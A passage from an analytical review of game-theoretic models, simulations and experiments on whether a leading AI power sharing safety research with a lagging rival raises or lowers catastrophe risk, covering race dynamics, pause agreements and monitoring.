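Here shared safety research helps the leader, contrary to the usual fear that it helps the laggard catch up. While both powers were waiting, the laggard had time to draw level. Once the advanced system is safe enough to deploy, the leader goes first and nearly always settles the race in the first period. This result depends on the leader having a stronger system that it was holding back for safety reasons, and on the illustration's assumption that an advanced system fails harmlessly only 5% of the time. If advanced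 deployments usually failed harmlessly, the laggard would keep more of its chance of winning.

A given safety improvement is more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high. When Stafford, Trager and Dafoe double enmity to 0.6, total risk peaks at a higher level and at a higher deployment risk, because powers that dread defeat keep deploying systems that milder rivals would hold back. Since bitter rivals already hold back little, making their systems safer mostly just reduces the risk, whereas moderate rivals may respond by deploying systems they had held back. Hostility is still bad in itself, since raising enmity never lowers the minimum risk of disaster in the model.

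The paper suggests that researchers may sometimes do better to wait to share a line of safety work until it has progressed far enough to reduce the danger substantially. It gives the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have refrained from fielding for fear of killing civilians or accidentally escalating a crisis. A partial improvement might convince them that the weapons are good enough. The paper also suggests making a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states use that version instead of the more dangerous one. This is consistent with what the one-shot models imply about fixes for systems a rival already runs.

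Stafford, Trager and Dafoe prove that total risk can rise and then drop in this way, but their proof covers only two evenly matched powers. It also requires that a basic system's chance of settling the race be neither too high nor too low, and that its risk at level 2 be small. For a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical computation over a wide range of settings.

### Frustrated laggards and hopeless ones

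In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, a larger lead always made the race safer because the leader could be more cautious. But a lead may be dangerous once the laggard can cause a disaster by itself. A laggard that expects to lose but has a system with some chance of winning may deploy that system before learning how to do so safely. If it caught up, it could offer the same performance at lower risk and would have less reason to hurry. If it were so far behind that its system would almost certainly achieve nothing, it would give up rather than gamble.

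The paper's Proposition 2 makes this exact. Call the risk at the limit of knowledge δ₀ and the risk of the basic system at level 2 δ₁. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the chances that the basic and the advanced system fail harmlessly. Then 1 − σ₁ is the chance that deploying a basic system settles the race one way or the other, which the paper calls low-tech performance. Suppose that δ₁ is low enough, δ₀ is in an intermediate range, and progress (α) is either slow enough or fast enough. There is then a threshold τ, somewhere between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁, such that:

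- if e(1 − σ₁) > τ, the laggard deploys, and a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie;
- if 2δ₁ < e(1 − σ₁) ≤ τ, the laggard waits unless it catches up, and a tie is more dangerous than a gap;
- if e(1 − σ₁) ≤ 2δ₁, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, and there is no risk in either position.

A frustrated laggard is the greater danger when both defeat would be very bad for it and its second-rate system has a decent chance of deciding the outcome. More of one can make up for less of the other, but only up to a point, and a laggard with almost no enmity toward its rival won't gamble however good its system is. The paper compares Britain, which would hardly cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, with Russia, which might.

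The lower limit, 2δ₁, comes from comparing what a tied power gains and risks by deploying a basic system. If both powers wait for mastery, each has a one-half chance of losing the race, and so an expected loss of e/2. A power that deploys a basic system avoids this expected loss with probability 1 − σ₁ but risks a disaster with probability δ₁. It therefore gains by deploying if (1 − σ₁)e/2 is greater than δ₁. In the paper's illustration of the proposition, δ₁ is 1%, so if a basic system settles the race 13% of the time, both powers wait for mastery as long as enmity is no higher than about 0.15.

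In the same illustration, δ₀ is 11%. A frustrated laggard that catches up keeps deploying a basic system, but its risk of disaster falls from 11% to 1%. This is the model's best case for helping a laggard, and it arises where enmity is highest.

The pattern in Proposition 2 also holds in several variations of the model. With one leader and two laggards, or two leaders and one laggard, a full tie is still the safest position when enmity and low-tech performance are both high. The pattern also holds if a disaster harms only the power that caused it, although the leader then has one less reason to rush, because a disaster caused by the laggard would not harm it. If no level of knowledge is perfectly safe, a large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest position when either is low.

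One of the model's more doubtful assumptions is that a laggard's chance of success with a given system, once its turn comes, doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe point out that a race could instead end when the laggard gives up. They expect that corner-cutting would then be worst around the point where catching up becomes hopeless, because one more risk could make the most difference there.

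Catching up in this model also involves more than receiving safety research. A power that moves from level 1 to level 2 learns both to run its old system safely and to build a better one, and shared safety research could deliver only the first. If the laggard is already deploying its system, sharing has no downside for the leader, because it lowers the risk of disaster without creating a stronger competitor. But if the laggard was waiting, the research may give it a reason to deploy.

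### The laggard's last chance

Neither result shows how the two powers divide the gains, but a much simpler case does. This case isn't in the paper, and its figures are invented. A laggard has one system and one opportunity to use it. If it waits, or if its system fails harmlessly, it is certain to lose, so it gets −e and the leader gets 0. If it deploys, it causes a disaster with probability d, wins with probability w, or fails harmlessly with probability f. In a disaster, both sides get −1. If the laggard wins, it gets 0 and the leader gets −e, since both have the same enmity.

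Deploying gives the laggard −d − ef, and waiting gives it −e. So it gambles if

d < e(1 − f)

which contains the same product as Proposition 2, enmity times the chance of settling the race. With an enmity of 0.6 and a 50% chance of harmless failure, the laggard gambles only if the risk of disaster is below 0.30. If the laggard is so far behind that its system would fail harmlessly 90% of the time, the limit is 0.06.

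Now let the leader share a safety finding, starting from a disaster risk of 0.35.

| Disaster risk if the laggard deploys | Laggard's choice | Laggard's payoff | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Waits | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Gambles | −0.55 | −0.40 |
| 0.10, avoided disasters become wins | Gambles | −0.40 | −0.34 |
| 0.10, avoided disasters become harmless failures | Gambles | −0.49 | −0.25 |

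Cutting the risk from 0.35 to 0.25 makes the laggard gamble. The laggard gains 0.05, while the leader loses eight times as much, 0.40. Of that loss, 0.25 comes from the new risk of disaster and 0.15 (0.25 × 0.6) from the new risk of defeat. Both absolute and relative gains therefore favour the laggard.

A further cut in disaster risk from 0.25 to 0.10 helps both sides, because the laggard was going to deploy anyway. The split depends on what happens in the cases where a disaster no longer occurs. If the system works in those cases, the laggard gains 0.15 and the leader 0.06. If it fails harmlessly, these gains are reversed. More generally, if the laggard is already gambling and the finding cuts disaster risk by x, one side gains x and the other gains x(1 − e). Neither is worse off as long as a disaster is worse than defeat.

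This gives the leader a reason to care about how a technique makes a system safe. The leader gets most of the benefit from a control that shuts the system down when it misbehaves, which turns disasters into harmless failures. Most of the benefit goes to the laggard if the technique instead turns disasters into successes by making the system do its job properly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* can't show this difference because it holds the chance of harmless failure fixed while the disaster risk changes, so every avoided disaster becomes a success.

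The case also changes the earlier advice about half-measures. In the one-shot illustration, a leader that had decided to help a held-back rival did better to help a lot. Here, more help limits the damage once the laggard has begun to gamble, but it never makes up for having started the gamble. Even with no risk of disaster, a laggard that wins half the time leaves the leader 0.30 worse off than if the laggard had stayed out.

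A leader may not know whether its rival is already gambling. Suppose the disaster risk is 0.25 and the finding would cut it to 0.10. A laggard with an enmity of 0.6 is already deploying. One with an enmity of 0.4 accepts a risk of at most 0.20, so it waits at 0.25 but would deploy at 0.10. If avoided disasters become wins, sharing gains the leader 0.06 when the laggard is already deploying and loses it 0.34 when the laggard is waiting, so the leader should share only if it is at least 85% sure that the laggard is already deploying. If avoided disasters become harmless failures, the leader gains 0.15 or loses 0.25, and needs to be only 62.5% sure. Good intelligence about what a rival has deployed may therefore matter more to the decision than any estimate of how good the finding is.

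Reducing the laggard's enmity works better than either kind of finding in this case. If the leader could lower it from 0.6 to 0.4 while the risk stood at 0.25, the laggard would stop gambling and the leader would gain 0.40. In practice this would mean convincing the laggard that losing is survivable, perhaps through a guaranteed share of the benefits or a credible promise not to use the lead to coerce it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe likewise think that building trust may be better than widening or narrowing the gap. Such promises are hard to believe from a power about to gain a lasting advantage, a problem that safety findings don't have.

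The last-chance case exaggerates the pressure on a laggard to gamble, because real laggards seldom face certain defeat. If the leader might suffer a setback, waiting is worth more, so the laggard needs better odds before it gambles. The last-chance case also assumes that the leader doesn't react, but a leader that expects a gamble may deploy early to preempt it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that some officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This is a judgement about how leaders might reason, not an observation of what they do. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support, since fear of falling behind helped push players towards unsafe choices.

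### A leader that can pause

Safety progress can also favour restraint, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum, while a safety threshold rises steadily. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk may grow with the distance above it. The firms share one threshold, so the model in effect assumes that they have already pooled their safety research.

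Suppose the risk of disaster is constant at 0.45 per unit of time whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, and that a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 2 while its rival's development lowers them at a rate of 1. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, both firms racing is an equilibrium, but they cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If safety advances at 80% of that speed, they can sustain one, and racing regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium. Intuitively, when safety advances faster, a firm gives up less growth by keeping to its pace.

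This differs so much from the 2022 result because safety research has a different effect in each model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a finding makes a particular deployment less risky, and a power that had been avoiding it goes ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can avoid all risk by following a rising safety threshold, and faster progress makes that path more profitable. A one-off fix for a dangerous system resembles the first situation, while a steady shared research programme that both powers expect to continue is closer to the second. The models also differ in which firms create risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as in the related *Racing to Ruin*, only the leading firm's capability creates risk, so a laggard can't cause a disaster while it is behind.

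In the cooperative equilibrium, the firm that is behind always develops at full speed, and the leader may slow down or stop until its rival catches up. A leader that does this gives up its whole lead, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the rival does next. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that starts slightly ahead slows down to the pace at which safety advances. If its rival also slows down after catching up, both continue without risk. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. When safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to race and keep its lead, regardless of the danger.

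The players in this model are firms that care only about profits, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A state that catches up with its rival may gain more than market share, and a leader that lets its rival catch up takes a risk that the profit figures don't include.

### Sharing discoveries with a laggard that stays out

If the laggard's own efforts worry the leader, the leader could try offering it benefits in return for leaving the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, through which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology. This paper is also a preliminary draft, apparently without a journal version. It models discoveries in general rather than safety research, so it is relevant here mainly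 for what it implies about the size of the lead.

In each period, each power can pay for research that sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Any discovery may be "transformative AI", an advance that ends the race and gives its owner a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

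Under this arrangement, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first and avoids accidents in the laggard's laboratories, but it gives up its monopoly on the discoveries it hands over. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research or suffering the accidents that come with it.

Stafford and Trager give an example in which the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard thinks its chance of winning is good enough that it would rather race. If the lead is three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. They call this the Goldilocks effect, since the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

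In the example, the leader gains 0.45 per period permanently by keeping one discovery to itself. The laggard's accidents would reduce the leader's payoff by an expected 0.25 per period, but only until the race ends. If nothing else mattered, the leader would break the deal. But the difference between winning and losing transformative AI is 5 per period, so even a modest chance of being overtaken is enough to make it honor the deal. If Stafford and Trager reduce that difference to 2, the leader won't share, whatever the size of its lead. Higher stakes make this sort of cooperation easier, which one would not guess from the one-shot models.

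The upper limit on the gap disappears if the laggard's accidents are harmful enough. The leader will then share with a rival that has no prospect of winning, only to keep it from experimenting. This is the paper's clearest case for helping a distant laggard, and it depends entirely on accidents harming both sides. A bargain may also be unnecessary, because if ordinary discoveries aren't worth much, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out by itself and the leader shares nothing.

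Paying the laggard in money instead of technology sometimes fails, because a laggard that takes the money and does no research falls further behind until the leader no longer needs to pay. If the laggard can see this coming, it starts racing while it still has a chance, and the deal never takes effect. Sharing discoveries holds the gap steady, so the laggard can still return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to honour the agreement.

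Stafford and Trager's historical case follows the same pattern. In 1958, American intelligence judged several of the countries that later objected to the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty capable of building a bomb within a decade. They were close enough to a bomb to be worth a concession, and the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Most countries were also far enough from a bomb that giving up the pursuit of one for that access was a good exchange. The case is suggestive, but security guarantees from the superpowers also helped persuade some countries.

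The model has no separate variable for shared safety research, but it does have one for the cost of accidents, which a safety finding that both powers can use would lower. Suppose a laggard is so far behind that it will never win, but a discovery is still worth 0.35 per period to it. If future payoffs count for 5% less with each period that passes, as in the paper, a discovery is worth 6.65 in total, and a 25% chance of making one is worth about 1.66. Research costs 1, plus the expected harm from accidents. If that harm is 1, research costs 2 and the laggard stays out. If a safety finding reduces the harm to 0.25, research costs 1.25 and the laggard enters the race.

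The leader also has less reason to offer concessions for the laggard to stop its experiments, because they are less of a threat. A leader that wants the laggard to stay out of the race might therefore do better to offer its safety findings as part of a deal than to publish them before negotiating. This does not apply if the laggard will race whatever the leader offers. In that case, withholding safety research gives the leader no bargaining power, and the laggard's accidents still affect the leader.

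A wide lead can also make the leader less willing to share when there is no race to transformative AI to win. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study transfers of dual-use technology from a developed to a developing country when both spend resources on arms because neither can be sure of keeping what it produces. The leader has an incentive to block a transfer when the technological distance is large, output is insecure and the laggard can absorb only part of what it receives. Their model concerns productive technology, which the laggard can turn into income and then into arms. Safety research raises the same worry only to the extent that it makes the laggard's systems more useful as well as less dangerous.

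## Simulations of a race between a leading and a following country

The race models described so far give each country a fixed score or one of three levels of knowledge. Simulations let both countries advance month by month, so researchers can estimate whose systems would cause a disaster and how much equal safety knowledge would help. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) simulates two unnamed countries to study how long rivals could sustain an agreement to pause AI development, and whether joint commitments on safety research would make it last longer.

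### How the simulation works

Capability runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering side of AI research, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader puts half of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers, and gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. It takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 but only three more to reach 1, because computing power keeps growing and better models speed up research.

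The laggard starts six months behind and advances at a speed of

own research + δ × (leader's capability − laggard's capability)

The second term is diffusion, meaning what the laggard picks up from the leader's discoveries. It closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the laggard's progress at the start. The laggard's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed for the same capability and date. If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the laggard's catch-up time, the time it needs to make up a six-month lag, is 12 months.

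Each country's systems have a monthly chance of causing a catastrophe, which is

(danger of having systems this capable + danger of the current advance) × e<sup>−S</sup>

where S is the country's stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the leader's usual rate adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger to 36% of what it would have been. The laggard learns half as fast, so a year cuts its danger only to 60%. After two years the figures are 13% and 36%, and the laggard's systems are almost three times as dangerous as the leader's would be at the same capability and speed. Equal safety knowledge would remove this difference, which grows every month.

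Several of the main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group gives its risk figures "for the sake of example".

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time from capability 0 to 1 at full speed | 18 months | Forecasters' example |
| Chance of catastrophe from the leader alone at full speed | 75% | Forecasters' example |
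| Laggard's lag and catch-up time | 6 and 12 months | Forecasters' judgement |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Laggard's rate of safety learning | Half the leader's | Assumption |
| Leader's rate of safety learning | 0.086 a month | Fitted so that a 12-month pause cuts the 75% to 40% |
| Diffusion | 10.6% of the gap a month | Fitted to the lag and catch-up time |
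| Value of survival and of control, cost of monitoring | See below | Chosen without evidence |

None of the simulation's inputs is measured directly. The lag is the easiest to check against real models. The rate of safety learning is much harder to check, and a great deal depends on it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a regulator can't guarantee both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay without knowing the minimum that safety research will achieve. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how the parts of a race interact than about the size of any risk.

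### Whose systems cause the disaster

If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%, and the leader's systems account for most of that risk. Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches a capability of 1, for example because its AI can protect against the other country's. Each country's share of the risk changes if the leader slows down while the laggard continues at full speed.

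| Leader's policy | Disaster from the leader's systems | Disaster from the laggard's systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed (50% capability research) | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| 5% capability research, 25% safety research | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| 2.5% capability research, 5% safety research | 24% | 33% | 57% |
| 0.85% capability research, 5% safety research | 13% | 59% | 72% |

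(Some totals differ from the sum because of rounding.)

The 2.5% case is the best the leader can do if it keeps safety research at 5%, chooses a constant share for capability research and insists on staying ahead. In that case, the laggard's systems cause more than half of the disasters, compared with a sixth in the all-out race. If the leader slows down further, total risk rises again because the laggard has more time to develop dangerous systems. A cautious leader therefore has much more to gain from a safer laggard than a reckless leader does.

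Another set of runs tests this directly. Both countries now continue until they reach a capability of 1, so the laggard's systems remain dangerous after the leader has finished. The columns differ only in how the laggard acquires safety knowledge.

| Leader's policy | Laggard learns at half the leader's usual rate | Laggard learns at the leader's usual rate | Laggard learns at half the rate and adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
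|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Longest pause that keeps the lead, with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| 7.7% capability research, 25% safety research | 90% | 51% | 35% |

If the laggard adopts half of the leader's safety progress, total risk falls by 55 points when the leader goes slowly and spends heavily on safety, but by only 5 points when both race. In the race, the leader's own systems have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, regardless of what the laggard learns. The slower leader also has more safety progress to share, because spending 25% of its budget on safety makes it learn roughly 1.6 times as fast as usual. Safety sharing and restraint by the leader therefore reinforce each other, and sharing is a poor substitute for slowing down.

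### Matched safety research during a pause

In the next scenario, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research. If the agreement holds and the danger again ends with the first arrival, a 12-month pause cuts total risk from 80% to 27%, and longer pauses cut it further. Gan then adds a term that commits the laggard to as much safety research as the leader, so that the two have equal safety knowledge at every date. The term requires equal effort, but handing over findings could also equalize their knowledge.

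| Length of the pause | Risk without the term | Cut from matched research | Risk with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| 24 months | 6.7% | 39% | 4.1% |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 32% | 1.6% |

The term lowers the risk most for the shortest pause, by about 6 percentage points, and least for the longest, by 0.7 points. The reduction is also larger if AI develops slowly. If going from capability 0 to 1 takes 36 months instead of 18, a 36-month pause leaves a risk of 10.3%, of which 8.9 points come from the laggard. Matched research cuts the total to 1.5%.

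The term also makes the agreement last longer. During a pause, each side is tempted to advance in secret, and the temptation grows because both keep adding computing power. The capability gap stays the same, but the later the laggard breaks the agreement, the faster it can close the gap. It would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two years. The leader has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on, so it needs more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a delay before rivals can see new capabilities likewise makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before the other reacts.

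To put a date on this, Gan gives each country four payoffs: C = 2.5 if both keep to the pause, T = 3.2 if it breaks out and gets away with it, R = 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts development and both get the racing payoff. Monitoring costs each country η = 27 for each detection per month that it can expect to make. The pause is worth keeping as long as the catch-up time is at least

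η × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / (C − R) = 27 × ln(2.2/1.5) / 1.5 = 6.9 months

The catch-up time falls below this threshold at month 18.9. Even before then, the protection is modest because this level of monitoring would miss 68% of secret advances. It deters cheating only because a country that is caught loses so much.

Matched research makes only the cooperative outcome safer, because that term of the agreement applies only while both sides comply. Gan assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe in the cooperative outcome and cuts it by 32%, the reduction in the simulations, to 6.8%. This raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and the pause justifies more monitoring, so the catch-up time needed falls from 6.9 to 5.4 months, and the agreement lasts to month 25.5. The agreement still lasts longer than it would without matched research as long as inspecting the safety programmes adds no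 more than 27% to the cost of monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement further, to month 31.8. Both dates fall well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the proposal that motivated the paper.

Each country gains about 0.1 from the term. The gains are equal because the game gives both countries the same stakes in avoiding a disaster, so it can't show that matched research favours either side.

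### What the laggard could do with the research

The equation for the laggard's speed doesn't include safety knowledge. The laggard always runs as fast as it can, like the reckless laggard in the one-shot illustration, so learning to make its systems safer never lets it deploy stronger ones. The simulation rules out by assumption the main reason a leader might refuse to share. Its results apply to a laggard at its capability ceiling, and we can infer little from them about one held back by safety problems.

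According to the equations, if the safety research also made the laggard's own research 46% faster, this omitted effect would cancel the 6.6 months that matched research adds to the agreement, which would end at month 18.9 again. A secret programme that starts later in the pause is faster only because the laggard's research capacity has grown. That capacity doubles every 12 months, so it grows by 46% in 6.6 months. Even with the 46% speedup, the laggard would still be slow, at 19% of the leader's pace instead of 13%.

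The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. As a rough guess, it supposes that a company putting 25% of its computing power into safety research gains as much capability as if it had put another 5% into capability research. For a laggard already putting half of its computing power into capability research, that would raise research speed by about 5% and shorten the agreement by less than a month. This estimate is low because it ignores any capability the laggard gains during the pause, and a laggard waiting for a safety fix could gain far more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) allows safety work to advance capability, but only within one country. It finds that committing in advance to fixed shares of computing power has little downside unless safety work has this side effect.

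A second assumption, which may matter more, is that once the agreement ends, the laggard goes back to its own safety programme and the payoffs from cheating and racing are the same as if it had learned nothing extra. But a country can't easily unlearn a technique. Suppose the knowledge also reduces the risk of catastrophe by 32% when one side breaks out or both race. Racing is then worth 1.38 instead of 1.0, and cheating 3.52 instead of 3.2. The formula now requires a catch-up time of 12.6 months, longer than the laggard's even at the start, so the agreement never starts. Each country gets 1.38 from racing, less than the 1.64 it would have got from a monitored pause at the outset without matched research. If half of the reduction carries over, the agreement lasts to about month 13. Matched research extends the agreement only if less than roughly a quarter of the reduction carries over.

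These variations aren't in the paper, but one of its tests supports the same conclusion. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the simulation, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the laggard cheat than start racing again, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Six months of safety research reduce the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement is sustainable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the leader's full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only to month 0.1. Safety knowledge that both sides keep can therefore help an agreement when a race looks very likely to end in catastrophe, but undermine it when the risk looks lower.

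The value of a successful breakout is also debatable. In the simulation, a laggard that cheats from the first day while the leader waits 36 months overtakes the leader. But the laggard then has nobody to copy, and the original leader still reaches a capability of 1 first, at month 39.6. The temptation to cheat is as strong as the payoffs imply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to coerce others.

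### Closer rivals and unequal stakes

The lagging country in the main example depends heavily on copying. If more of its progress comes from its own research, it catches up faster when the leader stops, even with the same six-month gap.

| Change from the main example | Catch-up time at the start | Agreement lasts to month |
|---|---|---|
| None (81% of laggard's progress from diffusion) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
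| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Laggard keeps pace without diffusion | 6.0 | Never starts |
| Laggard has the leader's computing power, no diffusion | 4.4 | Never starts |
| Leader expects 45% of control after a race | 12.0 | 25.7 |
| Leader expects 55% | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% | 12.0 | 2.9 |

Two countries with equal capability have no gap to close, so Gan asks how large a lead a cheater would need to build. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, but it never starts if six months' worth is enough. A long lag therefore gives a leader more room to cooperate, but only if the laggard couldn't close it on its own.

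The last three rows concern how the countries would divide control of the future if they raced and survived. The main example gives each country half. A laggard that expects less than half gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat, which shortens the agreement. If the leader expects 60% and matched research again lowers the cooperative risk to 6.8%, the agreement lasts until about month 9 under the formula, instead of month 2.9. The leader gains 0.11 from the lower risk and the laggard 0.08, because the leader has more to lose in a disaster. So when the stakes are unequal, even a safety term that fills gaps only in the laggard's knowledge can give the leader the larger gain.

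### How position changes the incentive to race

The laggard in the simulation doesn't speed up when its systems become safer, but competitors in other models do. In Gan's companion model, racing companies that must spend a quarter of their computing power on safety raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, the most the requirement allows, taking the extra from their customers. This is part of why they still face a 53.6% risk. If safety research instead becomes 25% more productive, risk falls from 75% to 66%, but it would fall to 63% if the companies didn't speed up. Across the cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, a partial form of risk compensation. Because no company starts ahead, the model doesn't show whether a leader or a laggard would speed up more.

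*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a leader from a laggard. Each country chooses once whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a disaster, both get −C. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% risk of disaster. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

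Let P be the leader's chance of winning when both sides behave alike, and let B measure how much racing improves a country's odds against a rival that pauses. If the leader pauses, the laggard also pauses when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × P − 1

The leader's condition is the same, with 1 − P in place of P. With W = 1 and B = 1.5, two equal powers will each pause beside a pausing rival only if C, the harm from a disaster, is at least 1.6. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, the laggard's threshold rises to 3.6, while the leader will pause beside a pausing rival whatever the value of C. The leader will probably win without taking risks, whereas the laggard's best hope is to race. Between the values of C where both race and those where both pause, there is therefore a range where the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

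The model does not include shared safety research. The figures below are for a case in which a shared finding halves the risk of racing, from 15% to 7.5%, for whoever wins. In this case, the chance of winning is still 88% and racing brings the same speed advantage as before.

| Cost of disaster (C) | Behaviour | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both pause → only the laggard races | 0.88 → 0.48 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0% → 2.8% |
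| 2 | Only the laggard races → both race | 0.51 → 0.66 | 0.21 → −0.04 | 5.7% → 7.5% |

The same finding helps the laggard in one case and the leader in the other, and total danger rises in both. When the countries greatly fear a disaster, the finding leads the laggard to stop pausing. When they fear it less, the laggard is already racing, and the leader stops pausing instead. Who benefits therefore depends on which side was close to changing its behaviour as well as on the size of the lead. These jumps are exaggerated because each country can choose only a full pause or an all-out race. Roussel and colleagues mention an intermediate option, continuing with more safety work, as a possible extension.

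Their conclusion that a sufficiently terrible disaster makes countries pause conflicts with the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026). That model covers the last moment of a race, when each country must deploy its system or let its rival deploy first. If both systems are equally likely to fail, a disaster is equally likely whichever country deploys, so its severity doesn't affect the choice. A country may then deploy even when it expects a loss, a situation Tan calls the suicide region. This result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. In the moratorium model, the rival may also pause, so the severity of a disaster does affect the choice.

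The cost also matters in Tan's model if one country believes that its own system is safer. Let the winner's prize be V, the cost of deployment I and the cost of disaster D, and suppose that the loser gets no part of the prize. The advantage of deploying first is

(own chance of safety × V) − I + D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

The last term, the saviour premium, is the value of keeping a more dangerous system from going first. Tan calls the resulting pressure the Saviour's Trap, because the countries most worried about disaster may hurry the most. Sharing safety research would reduce the premium by making the rival safer, though the paper doesn't draw this conclusion.

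An example with invented numbers shows that this affects the two sides differently. Let I = 30 and D = 100, and suppose both countries agree that the leader's system is 90% likely to be safe and the laggard's 70%. The leader deploys once the prize is worth 11, but the laggard holds back until it is worth 71, because it would rather have the safer system go first. If the leader shares enough to make both systems 90% safe, both thresholds become 33. The leader then waits for a larger prize, but the laggard has less reason to wait. Suppose instead that each country believes its own system is 90% safe and its rival's only 70%. Both then deploy at 11. Sharing evidence that convinces them both systems are 90% safe would raise both thresholds to 33, provided that each can check the other's evidence for itself.

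## Race games and tournaments: how people behave when they are behind

Race models predict that a laggard will take risks if it can still catch the leader and give up if it can't. Whether real competitors behave this way matters for sharing, because the effect of a safety finding depends on whether the laggard was already taking risks. Nobody can run experiments on rival states, so the evidence comes from games played for small sums, sports tournaments and tabletop exercises.

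### A race game played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

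A player who made unsafe moves risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it did not reduce the rival's earnings.

The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 players. The last two columns below follow from the rules. For comparison, if both players always choose safe moves, each gets 59 points on average.

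| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Setback risk for a winner who plays unsafe that often | Average payoff if both always play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 6% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 33% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 51% | 7 |

Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting any data, that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. Players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand in a separate gambling task, also didn't predict how often they played unsafe.

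These groups also roughly show what happens when both sides receive the same safety finding, since a lower maximum makes every unsafe move less dangerous. The winner's setback risk is about 45 percentage points lower in the 10% group than in the 90% group. It would have been less than one point lower still if players in the 10% group had played unsafe only 56% of the time. There is some risk compensation, but it cancels almost none of the benefit.

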